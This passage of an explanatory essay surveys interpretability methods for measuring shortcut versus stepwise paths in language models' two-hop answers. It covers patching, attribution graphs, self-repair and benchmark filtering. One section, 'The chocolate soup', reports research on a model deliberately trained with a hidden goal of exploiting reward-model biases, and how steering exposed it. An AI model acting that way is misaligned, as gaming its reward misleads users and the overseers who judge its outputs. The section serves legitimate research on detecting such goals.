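direct effect = Y(Oakland, Texas) − Y(Dallas, Texas)

indirect effect = Y(Dallas, California) − Y(Dallas, Texas).

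Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortcut adds 2 to the score of the capital that matches the city, and the stepwise path adds 3 to the score of the capital that matches the state features. Y is then +5 on the Dallas prompt and −5 on the Oakland prompt, a total effect of −10. Changing only the city gives Y = −2 + 3 = +1, a direct effect of −4. Changing only the state features gives Y = 2 − 3 = −1, an indirect effect of −6. The shortcut accounts for 40 per cent of the total effect. Replacing the Texas features with California features in the Dallas experiments was roughly the indirect test, although the researchers chose the strength of the California features instead of copying them exactly.

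The two parts add up here only because the paths do not interact. In general,

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect + interaction,

where the interaction is Y(Oakland, California) − Y(Oakland, Texas) − Y(Dallas, California) + Y(Dallas, Texas). Four runs of the model are enough to calculate everything.

Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. This result is slightly harder to interpret because they measured each effect as the proportional change in a ratio. If two independent paths each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is a total effect of 3. For such paths, the sum is close to the total only when one of the two effects is small.

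A direct effect is also direct only relative to the chosen mediator. If the researcher's group of Texas features is incomplete, any effect that passes through the missing ones counts as direct. The shortcut estimate therefore covers everything that bypasses the known Texas features.

### Isolating one connection

Path patching narrows the test to a single route. To measure the direct link from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, a researcher would

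1. run the Dallas and Oakland prompts and save all the activity from both;
2. rerun the Dallas prompt with the Dallas features' output replaced by its Oakland counterpart, while holding the Texas features and everything else off the chosen route at their original values, and record the input that now reaches the "say Austin" features;
3. run the Dallas prompt once more, changing only that input, and let the later layers respond.

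The change in the output is the effect of that one link. It depends on which attention heads the researcher allows to carry the altered signal and whether those heads may change where they attend.

Circuit searches apply a similar test to every connection in the network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes one version, edge activation patching, which scores each connection by how much the output logit changes when the researcher ablates the signal along it. Even a small model has tens of thousands of connections between heads and MLP blocks, so many searches use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. But a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, and replacing a whole signal is a large one, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a path that is already strong enough to saturate the component that receives its signal.

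### The influence matrix of an attribution graph

An attribution graph contains estimates for every connection on one prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues combine them into scores for whole paths. They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that the inputs to any node add up to 1. Call the resulting table A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The influence matrix is

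B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A contains the paths with one edge. Multiplying A by itself gives the paths with two edges, each scored by the product of its two weights, and so on for longer paths. Each entry of B is therefore the combined strength of every path between two nodes. The series ends after a finite number of terms because edges only run forwards through the network.

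For example, suppose the score of "Austin" receives 2 from the Dallas features and 3 from the Texas features, and the Texas features receive 4 from the Dallas features and 1 from the word "state". Dividing each input by the total its target receives gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 into "Austin", and 0.8 and 0.2 into the Texas features.

| Path | Edges | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Austin | 1 | 0.40 |
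| Dallas → Texas → Austin | 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| "state" → Texas → Austin | 2 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Dallas has a total influence of 0.88 on the answer, of which 0.40 comes from the shortcut. Summing the series up to a given power of A gives the influence of all paths up to that length. Here the one-edge path carries 40 per cent and the two-edge paths 60 per cent, and the average path length is 1.6.

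These numbers are shares of influence, which is not quite the same as shares of the answer's score. Suppose a late feature also lowers the score of "Austin" by 5, as the confidence-regulating feature in the Dallas study might. The absolute inputs are then 2, 3 and 5, so the shortcut's share falls from 0.4 to 0.2 although it adds as much as before. Setting negative edges to zero, an option Ameisen and colleagues mention, avoids this but hides suppression. Dividing credit this way also ignores thresholds. The "say Austin" feature in the earlier example gets 4 of its 9 points from Texas and is inactive without them, yet Texas would receive only four-ninths of the credit.

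Path lengths also depend on the tool. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of transcoders that each write to a single layer, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The average path had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the single-layer version. The single-layer graph contained a seven-edge chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but the researchers warn that the result may differ from what the model does. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforced one another, and the cross-layer graph leaves this out. "Direct" shares measured with different kinds of graph are therefore not comparable.

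Some of the influence also starts at error nodes. On one example prompt, the prompt's tokens accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output with the cross-layer transcoder, but only 37 per cent with the single-layer transcoders. Error nodes accounted for the rest.

To check the scores against the real model, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated each feature in the graphs and measured how much the features after it changed. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Influence on the output also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's predictions better than the direct edges alone, which ignore longer paths. One layer after a disturbance, the substitute model and the real one changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences compounded over later layers. The scores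 are good enough to suggest which paths matter most, but not to show that the shortcut carries 40 per cent of an answer rather than 30.

### What goes wrong when researchers remove one path at a time

Even with a perfect way to remove a path, its share would depend on whether we measure in logits or probabilities. Suppose the shortcut adds 2 to the logit of "Austin", the stepwise path adds 3, and the only rival word has a logit of 1. The probability of "Austin" is then e^a ÷ (e^a + e^1), where a is its logit.

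| Paths running | Logit of "Austin" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0.98 |
| Stepwise only | 3 | 0.88 |
| Shortcut only | 2 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.27 |

Removing the shortcut causes a drop of 0.10 and removing the stepwise path causes a drop of 0.25, which add up to 0.35. Removing both causes a drop of 0.71. Testing each path separately and adding the results would therefore miss about half of their combined effect, because "Austin" is so far ahead of its rival that either path alone keeps it in front.

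Starting with neither path and adding them gives the opposite error. The shortcut alone raises the probability by 0.46 and the stepwise path alone by 0.61, which sum to 1.07, more than the joint effect of 0.71. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, offers a compromise by averaging each path's contribution over both orders in which the paths can be added. It gives the shortcut 0.28 and the stepwise path 0.43, which sum to the joint effect. This divides the credit fairly, but the averages don't correspond to anything in the model.

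This problem doesn't arise on the logit scale in this example, where the paths contribute 2 and 3, so researchers often measure effects on logits. Logits do not help when the paths themselves overlap. For example, there could be three models. In the first two, the shortcut alone gives 2 points and the stepwise path alone gives 3. In the third, neither path has any effect alone. The score when both paths are active depends on the kind of gate at which they meet.

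| Gate | Score with both | Lost without shortcut | Lost without stepwise path | Lost without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER (the contributions add) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| OR (the larger one counts) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| AND (both are necessary) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The effects of removing each path separately add up to only 1 of the 3 points at the OR gate, but to 10 points at the AND gate, where the total is 5. Telling these cases apart requires also removing both paths together, so measuring two paths takes four conditions, with both paths intact, each removed alone, and both removed.

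### When other components compensate

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that backup heads in GPT-2 Small compensate when other heads are removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When they knocked out an attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. They found this puzzling because it protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, which looks like a waste of parameters.

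Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation. They start with a head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct word. The term is broader in mediation analysis. They then replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measure how far the logit falls.

self-repair ≈ change in the logit + direct effect of the head

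If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, other components have compensated for about 0.3. This figure can also be negative for a helpful head, which means the removal made later components work worse. Rushing and Nanda do not count that as self-repair.

Compensation can change which of two paths appears more important. In the toy example, suppose that removing the stepwise path causes other components to add 1.5 points to the logit of "Austin". The logit then falls from 5 to 3.5 instead of to 2, and the probability of "Austin" falls by only 0.06. Removing the shortcut, with no compensation, still lowers the probability by 0.10, so the shortcut looks more important even though it adds less on an ordinary run.

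Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to normalisation, which rescales the rest of the stream when one contribution disappears, and partly to a few late neurons that oppose a particular head and do so less when it is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this earlier work concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They disagree, and propose that the compensating components oppose the removed component all along rather than reacting to its removal, which only takes away what they were opposing.

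A single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that responds in proportion, so they varied the damage gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the verdict, measured in logits. They called these the core. They then moved the core's activity in steps from its normal value towards the value it takes on the opposite statement. If the dose λ is +1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value, the contribution of a later neuron should follow a straight line:

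contribution = own part + γ × λ.

A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the verdict when the core is intact and does so less as the core's signal weakens. In Gemma 2 9B, one such neuron went from lowering the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers pushed the core to its opposite value and beyond.

Of the 81 units they examined that the core could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, at in-between doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. In GPT-2 Small's John-and-Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked.

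This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for this task. The researchers picked units whose output words relate to truth and falsity, so we can infer little about neurons in general from the proportion of counterweights. The linear relationship also held only between the core's two natural values. Nobody seems to have run the same test on two-hop questions.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the 0.5 in the earlier example is what the head writes, and the 0.2 is how much the answer would lose without the head after its counterweights relax. A study of shortcuts should report which of the two it measured. It should also use more than one dose. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt changes it by a different amount each time, and for most of these methods the data determines that amount. When Ahmad and colleagues disturbed two core neurons together,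 the later units often responded by more than the sum of the two separate responses, because each core neuron still carried part of the signal when the other was disturbed. This is the same error as in the toy table, but in real models and on the logit scale.

### The chocolate soup

The researchers who traced the Dallas prompt also found a case in which the weaker path decided the answer. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training documents described fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and the model learned to produce whatever those biases favoured. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate".

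In the attribution graph, features for reward-model biases supported that answer only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the support came from features active in ordinary recipes, such as those for herbs. These features had acquired a direct link to "chocolate". The model had apparently learned a fixed habit of recommending chocolate whenever the subject was food, on top of its general tendency to please reward models. When the researchers steered against the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", although a reader of the graph would conclude that the hidden goal hardly mattered.

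The two results are compatible, because whether the answer changes depends on how close the competing answer is. If the habit gives chocolate 4 points and the bias path gives it 0.5, while vegetables have 4.2, removing the bias path changes the answer even though that path supplies only a ninth of chocolate's support. Negative steering is also stronger than removal because it makes the features push the other way, so it could have overturned a larger lead. If vegetables had only 3.5 points, deleting the bias path would leave chocolate ahead at 4, but reversing it at double strength would bring chocolate down to 3. The bias features may also have acted through attention, which the graph does not cover. The experiment shows that the bias path can affect the answer, but gives little idea of its share.

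### Averages over many prompts

All these measures apply to one prompt at a time, but researchers usually report an average over a dataset. Standard circuit searches score each connection on every example, take the mean, and keep the connections with the highest means. Averaging hides whether some prompts rely on the shortcut and others on the stepwise path.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tested whether the usual quality check would catch such a mixture. That check is the faithfulness score,

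faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B on two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks clearly use different machinery. They then mixed the two datasets half and half and searched for one circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, slightly better than the 0.60 of the circuit found on boxes alone. Only 2 per cent of its connections were new. The rest came from one or both of the separate circuits.

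So a high score is no evidence that a dataset involves a single mechanism. This may be true even when the dataset covers only one task. The researchers wrote several versions of each task, varying features such as sentence structure or the number of people, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked for the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to recall the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Some failures may be slight, since the researchers counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise. Their four tasks did not include two-hop questions, but the warning applies to those too, because they vary at least as much in form.

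### Would a different set of neurons do as well?

Even on a single prompt, a path's share depends on which components the researcher counts as the path. The AI company Goodfire illustrated the usual approach in 2026 with a riddle about *The Lion King*, which Qwen3-32B correctly answered with "Scar". When the company removed 18 neurons from the "Lion King" group in an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

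Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. He wrote 20 two-hop chains of the form *The Lion King* → Simba → Scar ("Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?") and tested three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models nearly always answered both single-hop questions correctly but answered the combined question for only about half of the chains, which left 10 or 11 usable chains per model.

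For each chain, he chose 12 MLP neurons and set them to the activity they have on the first-hop question, whose answer is the bridge entity. In 8 or 9 chains per model, the model then began its answer with the bridge entity, such as "Simba". Random neurons never had this effect. He also tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In the *Lion King* chain, 4 neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third.

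Often no single subset was essential. Among the chains in which the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This was common when the model's lead for the right answer was small (13 of 15 chains) and less common when it was large (4 of 13). He chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming, but it makes sense because many different small changes can overturn a small lead. A count of sufficient subsets therefore partly measures how small the model's lead was.

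Another of his experiments shows that a measured share can depend on how the neurons are tested. On simple capital questions with two options, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons, the usual control, made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity on *other* capital questions also made almost no difference, because their values hardly changed from one question to the next. They apparently helped the model answer this kind of question in general and carried nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm. Zeroing such neurons would therefore give them a large share of any path they sat on, while swapping their activity between prompts, as in mediation analysis, would give them almost none.

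Yavuz's neuron groups for the two-hop chains did better on this test, since they affected other chains much less than their own. But activity from an unrelated chain still cut the model's lead sharply, so part of the effect came from disrupting the answer rather than supplying the bridge. The neurons were also all at the last word of the prompt, where the model may already have identified Simba. Two separate subsets that each produce "Simba" are therefore not evidence of two routes through the network, because they could be two copies of the same information at the end of one stepwise path.

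## What decides which path carries the answer?

Each measurement of a path's share applies to a single prompt, and the shares may differ on another prompt of the same kind. To find out why, researchers compare many kinds of question within one model. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with Llama 3 3B, which seemed to use an English antonym as a middle step, but not a film's director.

### Eighteen tasks of the same form

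Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks all have the form g(f(x)). Nine chain two facts, such as a landmark's country and that country's capital. Three ask for an antonym in another language, four are arithmetic, and two manipulate spellings and colours. Each prompt contains only ten worked examples and the new input, with no description of the task. In the film task, for example, the prompt pairs titles with years and never mentions a director. The researchers left out phrases like "the director of" because they might push the model towards the stepwise path.

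The analysis covered only questions for which the model could answer each hop separately. Some tasks allow two stepwise routes. To add 10 to 699 and double the result, a model can compute 709 and then double it to 1,418, or it can double 699 first to get 1,398 and then add 20. For these tasks, the model had to be able to answer the hops of both routes, and the analysis checked for either intermediate result.

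To measure how visible the intermediate result was, they used the logit lens, which ranks every token in the vocabulary at a given layer and position:

visibility = highest value of 1 ÷ (rank of the intermediate result), over all layers and all positions in the query.

A value of 1 means the intermediate result ranked first somewhere in the network, 0.5 means its best rank was second, and 0.1 means its best rank was tenth. The lens reads one token at a time, so the researchers tracked only the first token of each word or number. They discarded examples in which two of the terms start with the same token, such as "modern" and "moderno". Llama 3 3B gave at least ten usable correct answers on 12 of the 18 tasks.

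Averaged over all correct answers, the intermediate result peaked after the input and before the final answer, as expected if the model works in steps. But tasks differed widely. Almost every antonym-to-Spanish example had a highly visible antonym, while almost no film example had a visible director. Examples that involved adding 100 and doubling the result were spread more evenly between high and low visibility. Adding 10 instead of 100 changed the pattern even though the arithmetic has the same structure, so the form of a question doesn't determine the path.

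The intermediate result's average peak was weaker when the model answered incorrectly. Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mostly to an uneven mix of tasks, because the intermediate result was often clearly visible in the failures of individual tasks. The weaker peak therefore may not show that the stepwise path produces correct answers. Biran and colleagues similarly found that in Llama 3 8B the bridge entity appeared equally often in correct and failed queries.

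### Two groups of examples

In Llama 3 3B, 82 per cent of examples had a visibility either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In the four other models tested this way, the share was between 77 and 85 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that the model tends to handle a given example in one of two ways.

The scale exaggerates the split, however. A visibility of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and one below 0.1 means anywhere from eleventh to last among more than 100,000 tokens, so only eight ranks separate the two groups. An intermediate result that peaks in twelfth place, which would be a fairly strong signal, counts the same as one that never rises above random words. The share also depends on which tasks supply the most usable examples, since some tasks fall almost entirely at one end. The bridge entity is prominent on some questions and much less so on others, but this is weaker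 evidence for two distinct mechanisms than the split suggests.

### One shift for every question

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected the explanation lay in how the model represents the words. In older word-vector systems, some relations correspond to a fixed shift, so the shift from "France" to "Paris" is roughly the same as the shift from "Italy" to "Rome". If a single shift also leads from films to years, the model doesn't need to find the director first. The residual stream is a running sum, so adding a fixed vector is about the simplest change a layer can make to it.

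They tested this by fitting one shift, b, for each task:

vector of the answer ≈ vector of the input + b.

The input vector is the average of the vectors the model assigns to the input's tokens before the first layer. The answer vector is the one the model uses at the end to score the answer's first token. The researchers fitted b on 100 examples, then measured how closely the shifted input vectors pointed towards the right answer vectors on the rest.

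The better the shift fitted a task, the less visible the intermediate result was. Across tasks, a linear relationship with the fit accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in visibility (r² = 0.65). In the other four models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75. Accuracy was only weakly related to visibility (r² = 0.22) and to the fit (r² = 0.10), so a model can get answers right or wrong on either path.

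The correlation is strong, but it rests on 12 tasks that are not independent. Three begin with the same antonym step, and two begin with the same step from a product to its maker. A more serious concern is that the fit may depend on the kind of answer. Birth years are all similar tokens, so a shift that lands near the average year would point roughly towards every correct answer without picking out any of them. When shifts were fitted to each hop separately, the fit of the first hop, such as film to director, was almost unrelated to visibility (r² = 0.02), but the fit of the second hop, such as director to year, was fairly strongly related (r² = 0.51). The second hop and the complete task have the same answers, so similarity among those answers could explain why the fits of both are related to visibility.

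Another difficulty arises when the answer is a year. Llama 3 writes numbers in groups of up to three digits, so it produces Martin Scorsese's birth year, 1942, as "194" in one forward pass and "2" in the next. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the first pass, which needs only the decade, and a model might guess that from the film alone. Every digit had to be correct for an answer to count, but the model could identify the director in the second pass, which they did not measure.

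When the researchers read the middle layers with a version of Patchscopes, r² fell to 0.30, although tasks that showed an intermediate step under the logit lens generally still showed one. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to these intermediate results. A linear map, which can stretch and rotate the vectors as well as move them, predicted visibility less well, with an average r² of 0.53 over the five models.

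A model can have a representation that suits the direct path and still take the stepwise one. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" The model represents months on a circle with 12 positions, and moving eight positions from June would give February directly. Instead, the model converts the months to ordinary numbers, adds 6 and 8 to get 14 with the same 28 neurons it uses for plain sums, and converts 14 back into February. This doesn't contradict the correlation, because a circle of months is a different structure from a fixed shift.

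### Moving the intermediate result between tasks

Because the logit lens shows only that a word is present, Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a patching experiment to test whether the model uses it. They paired tasks that share the first hop but differ in the second, such as antonym-to-Spanish and antonym-to-German. They took the vector from a run on one task, at the layer and position where the intermediate result was most visible. They then inserted it into a run on the other task with a different input, at layer 18 and at a position about 70 per cent of the way through the query's tokens.

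Suppose the Spanish run starts from "bogus" and the German run from "fast". The vector comes from the German run, where "slow" is visible. The table uses these words as examples, but the changes it lists are averages that the researchers measured across the antonym tasks.

| Candidate answer | What it combines | Change after patching |
|---|---|---|
| "auténtico" | Spanish run's input, Spanish | −0.95 |
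| "lento" | German run's input, Spanish | +0.20 |
| "authentisch" | Spanish run's input, German | −0.40 |
| "langsam" | German run's input, German | +0.24 |

The rise of "lento" is the most informative result, because "lento" is the wrong answer to both prompts and the model could reach it by applying the Spanish run's second step to the "slow" from the German run. But the vector may also have carried some trace of "fast", and a direct route from "fast" to "lento" would give the same result. The rise of "langsam" suggests that the vector also carried the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. Both increases are small next to the fall of "auténtico", so the patch disrupted the original answer much more than it replaced it.

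The evidence was weaker for other tasks. The effects were smaller for questions about products and companies, though they were larger when the intermediate result was visible than when it was not. When the researchers moved vectors from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double", this mainly made the other run's final answer more likely, which gives little evidence about an intermediate step. The experiment therefore supports a working stepwise path mostly for antonyms. It also gives some reason to think that the visibility of an intermediate result reflects how much the model relies on it.

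### Why low or high visibility does not rule out a second path

The experiment tracks the stepwise path and assumes a shortcut when no intermediate result appears. It doesn't detect shortcuts directly, so it would miss a strong shortcut in an example that also has a highly visible intermediate result. The Dallas prompt probably has both.

For example, suppose the stepwise path adds 4 points to the answer's logit on one question and the shortcut adds 1. On a second question, the stepwise path adds 2 and the shortcut adds 3. If the bridge entity ranks first in the middle layers on both questions, both have a visibility of 1, even though the shortcut supplies a fifth of the support on the first and three-fifths on the second. To tell the two questions apart, a researcher would have to remove the paths separately and together, as in the four-condition test in the previous section.

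Low visibility of the bridge entity is also ambiguous. The entity's rank depends on the other words, so a shortcut that raises the answer and related words early could lower that rank without weakening the entity itself. The lens also misses some representations, as Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge. The low-visibility group probably contains many shortcuts, but we can't use its size to estimate how often models take them.

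### Larger models

Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that the compositionality gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20 to 100 per cent depending on the task. Across the 18 tasks, the share of examples where the model knew every hop did not predict the share where it could also combine them (r² = 0.00).

They compared models of different sizes on four representative tasks, with 100 examples of each. The gap fell from 72 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter version. In OLMo 2, an open family of models, it fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 32 billion. Each increase in size reduced the gap by less than the one before, and the gap was no smaller in the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the 70-billion-parameter model.

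Models that write out reasoning before they answer did better than similar models that do not. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the gap was 31 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, against 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, against 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Some improvement is expected, because writing the bridge entity down gives the model a fresh forward pass in which to look up the second fact. OpenAI has published little about how it built its two models, so they may differ in other ways too. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

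The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. When the researchers began each prompt with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it, perhaps because naming the two operations makes the stepwise path easier to start. But the gap measures only whether the final answer is right, so a smaller gap doesn't show that more of the answers went through the intermediate result.

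The effect of size is ambiguous for the same reason. A larger model may be better at chaining facts, but it can also memorise more compound facts whole, and either would reduce the gap. To separate these explanations, researchers need questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have memorised.

### Questions without a ready-made link

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built the SOCRATES dataset to test whether models can reason through the steps without shortcuts. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The stepwise path goes from her birth year, 1984, to the United States. A model could also reach that answer because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same documents, or because the United States is a common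 answer to questions about countries.

To block the first shortcut, they excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. To block the second, they chose relations carefully and removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or from a partial match. Unlike Biran and colleagues' filter, this one should remove facts that a model may have stored whole, such as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", because Yoko Ono and the song often appear in the same text. It should remove the Dallas question too.

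The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. When it was a country, the best models correctly answered about 80 per cent of the questions whose separate facts they knew, without writing out any reasoning, but this fell to about 5 per cent when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out the steps.

The figure for countries is some of the best evidence that large models can answer through a stepwise path alone, since the usual shortcuts should be missing. The figure for years suggests that many apparent successes on such questions don't come from the stepwise path. Without the filter, a model that answered "United States" to the Johansson question would seem to have worked out the year.

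The reason years are so difficult is less clear. Training text contains far more facts organised by country (capitals, currencies, languages, leaders) than by year, so the second hop may be weaker for years. There are also more relevant years than countries, and a year may take more than one token to write. The comparison does not separate these explanations, because the two groups of questions differ in all these ways at once.

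The filter is also limited by what researchers know about the training text, which many companies do not publish. SOCRATES tests models on questions where shortcuts are unlikely to be available. A model that can answer using only the stepwise path may still rely mostly on a shortcut when there is one, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean that the stepwise path carries 80 per cent of ordinary answers.

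Researchers can avoid guessing what a model's training text contained by training it on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to chain two invented facts but could chain an invented fact with a real one they had already learned.

A different kind of experiment shows directly that associations in the training text can control an answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which certain actors' names tended to appear with one verdict. The model classified reviews reliably, but attention heads inside it used the actor's name to steer the verdict before the model had processed the whole review. Replacing only the name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the classification, so the name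 had a causal effect. The task has no bridge entity, but it shows that a model can rely on a shortcut even when the prompt contains the evidence for a better answer.

### When form and content disagree

In some tasks, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and its knowledge of the world can only interfere. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied this with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Their basic prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters in place of A, B and C. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher score than B. They searched for the circuit in the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium because it did far better on the task than the smaller version.

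To find the parts that link the two premises, they changed the second B to a letter that appears nowhere else, as in "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so the right completion becomes B. They then restored activity from the original prompt one component at a time, and looked for components that brought back the preference for C. The circuit that emerged works in stages:

1. The prompt has already paired "All A are" with B, so when "all A are" comes up again, early layers favour repeating B.
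2. At the second B, several induction heads detect the repetition. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it.
3. At the position of C, an attention head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score.
4. Later heads carry information from the letters' positions to the end of the prompt, where C now beats B.

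The logit lens supported the third stage. The output of the layer-11 head lowers the score of whichever letter the head attends to. Kim and colleagues also report that the circuit is necessary, because averaging out its heads lowered performance, and sufficient, because those heads were enough when the researchers averaged out all the others.

Two routes can determine the output, and a head in layer 11 strongly influences which one does. One route is a shortcut that repeats the first premise, using only one of the two premises. The head suppresses this shortcut rather than producing the answer C itself, which leaves C as the stronger output.

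It is less clear whether this counts as logical reasoning. "All A are B" also follows from the premises, because it is one of them, so the model's task is to choose the informative conclusion over the redundant one. Suppressing a repeated term is enough for that in this form of argument, but it would give the wrong result for "All A are B. Some B are C", where "all A are C" does not follow. Kim and colleagues found that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for other forms of syllogism as well, but only for valid ones on which the model scored at least 60 per cent, so the model may still be suppressing repeated terms rather than reasoning logically. A case study in *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models (models trained only to predict text), argues more generally that conclusions that look valid can be by-products of mechanisms that produce plausible text, such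 as the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with ordinary words. Some arguments had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Others had false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", which still imply that all pilots are blond. The circuit remained necessary for these arguments, but other attention heads that encode general knowledge affected the result too. They call this "partial contamination" of the logical mechanism by beliefs from training. They found similar patterns of suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. The contributions of the attention heads were more complicated in larger models, which they take as support for the idea that contamination grows with model size, although larger models could also have more complicated circuits for other reasons.

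Queloz and Beckmann describe the logical circuit as "drowned out" by mechanisms that respond to content. In their example, a model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about apples and edible fruits. This comparison does not isolate the effect of content, because the first conclusion begins with "some" and the second with "all". Their reading also draws on a later study by Valentino and colleagues, who tried to reduce the influence of content by steering the model's activity. Kim and colleagues report a milder effect, in which content heads interfere with the logical circuit but the model still needs it.

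The clearest evidence that an unreliable path can override a reliable one comes from a simpler task, closing the right number of parentheses. Queloz and Beckmann report that Rai and colleagues (2025) found reliable mechanisms for this in language models, but that faulty ones sometimes outweighed them. Amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. This taught the models nothing new, so the correct path must already have been present but too weak to determine the answer.

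A path can also become too weak when the input is unlike the training data. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found that a small transformer trained to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan had an accurate internal map of the streets. But the model made impossible turns when the destination was much further away than in training, or when researchers forced it to take detours. It then represented the taxi's position on the map too weakly, and noise could make it select a wrong intersection.

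### Causes and correlations

In some of these studies, researchers intervened on a model or its input and saw the answer change. In others, they compared tasks, questions or models that differed in several ways at once.

| Possible influence | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well one shift fits the task | Compared 12 tasks in each of several models | Correlation |
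| Type of bridge entity | Compared questions about countries and years | Correlation |
| Size of the model | Compared models of the same family | Correlation, and only with accuracy |
| Misleading cues from training | Swapped actors' names in film reviews | Causal |
| Suppression of a competing answer | Restored and removed attention heads | Causal |
| Strength of a reliable mechanism | Amplified it in parentheses tasks | Causal |

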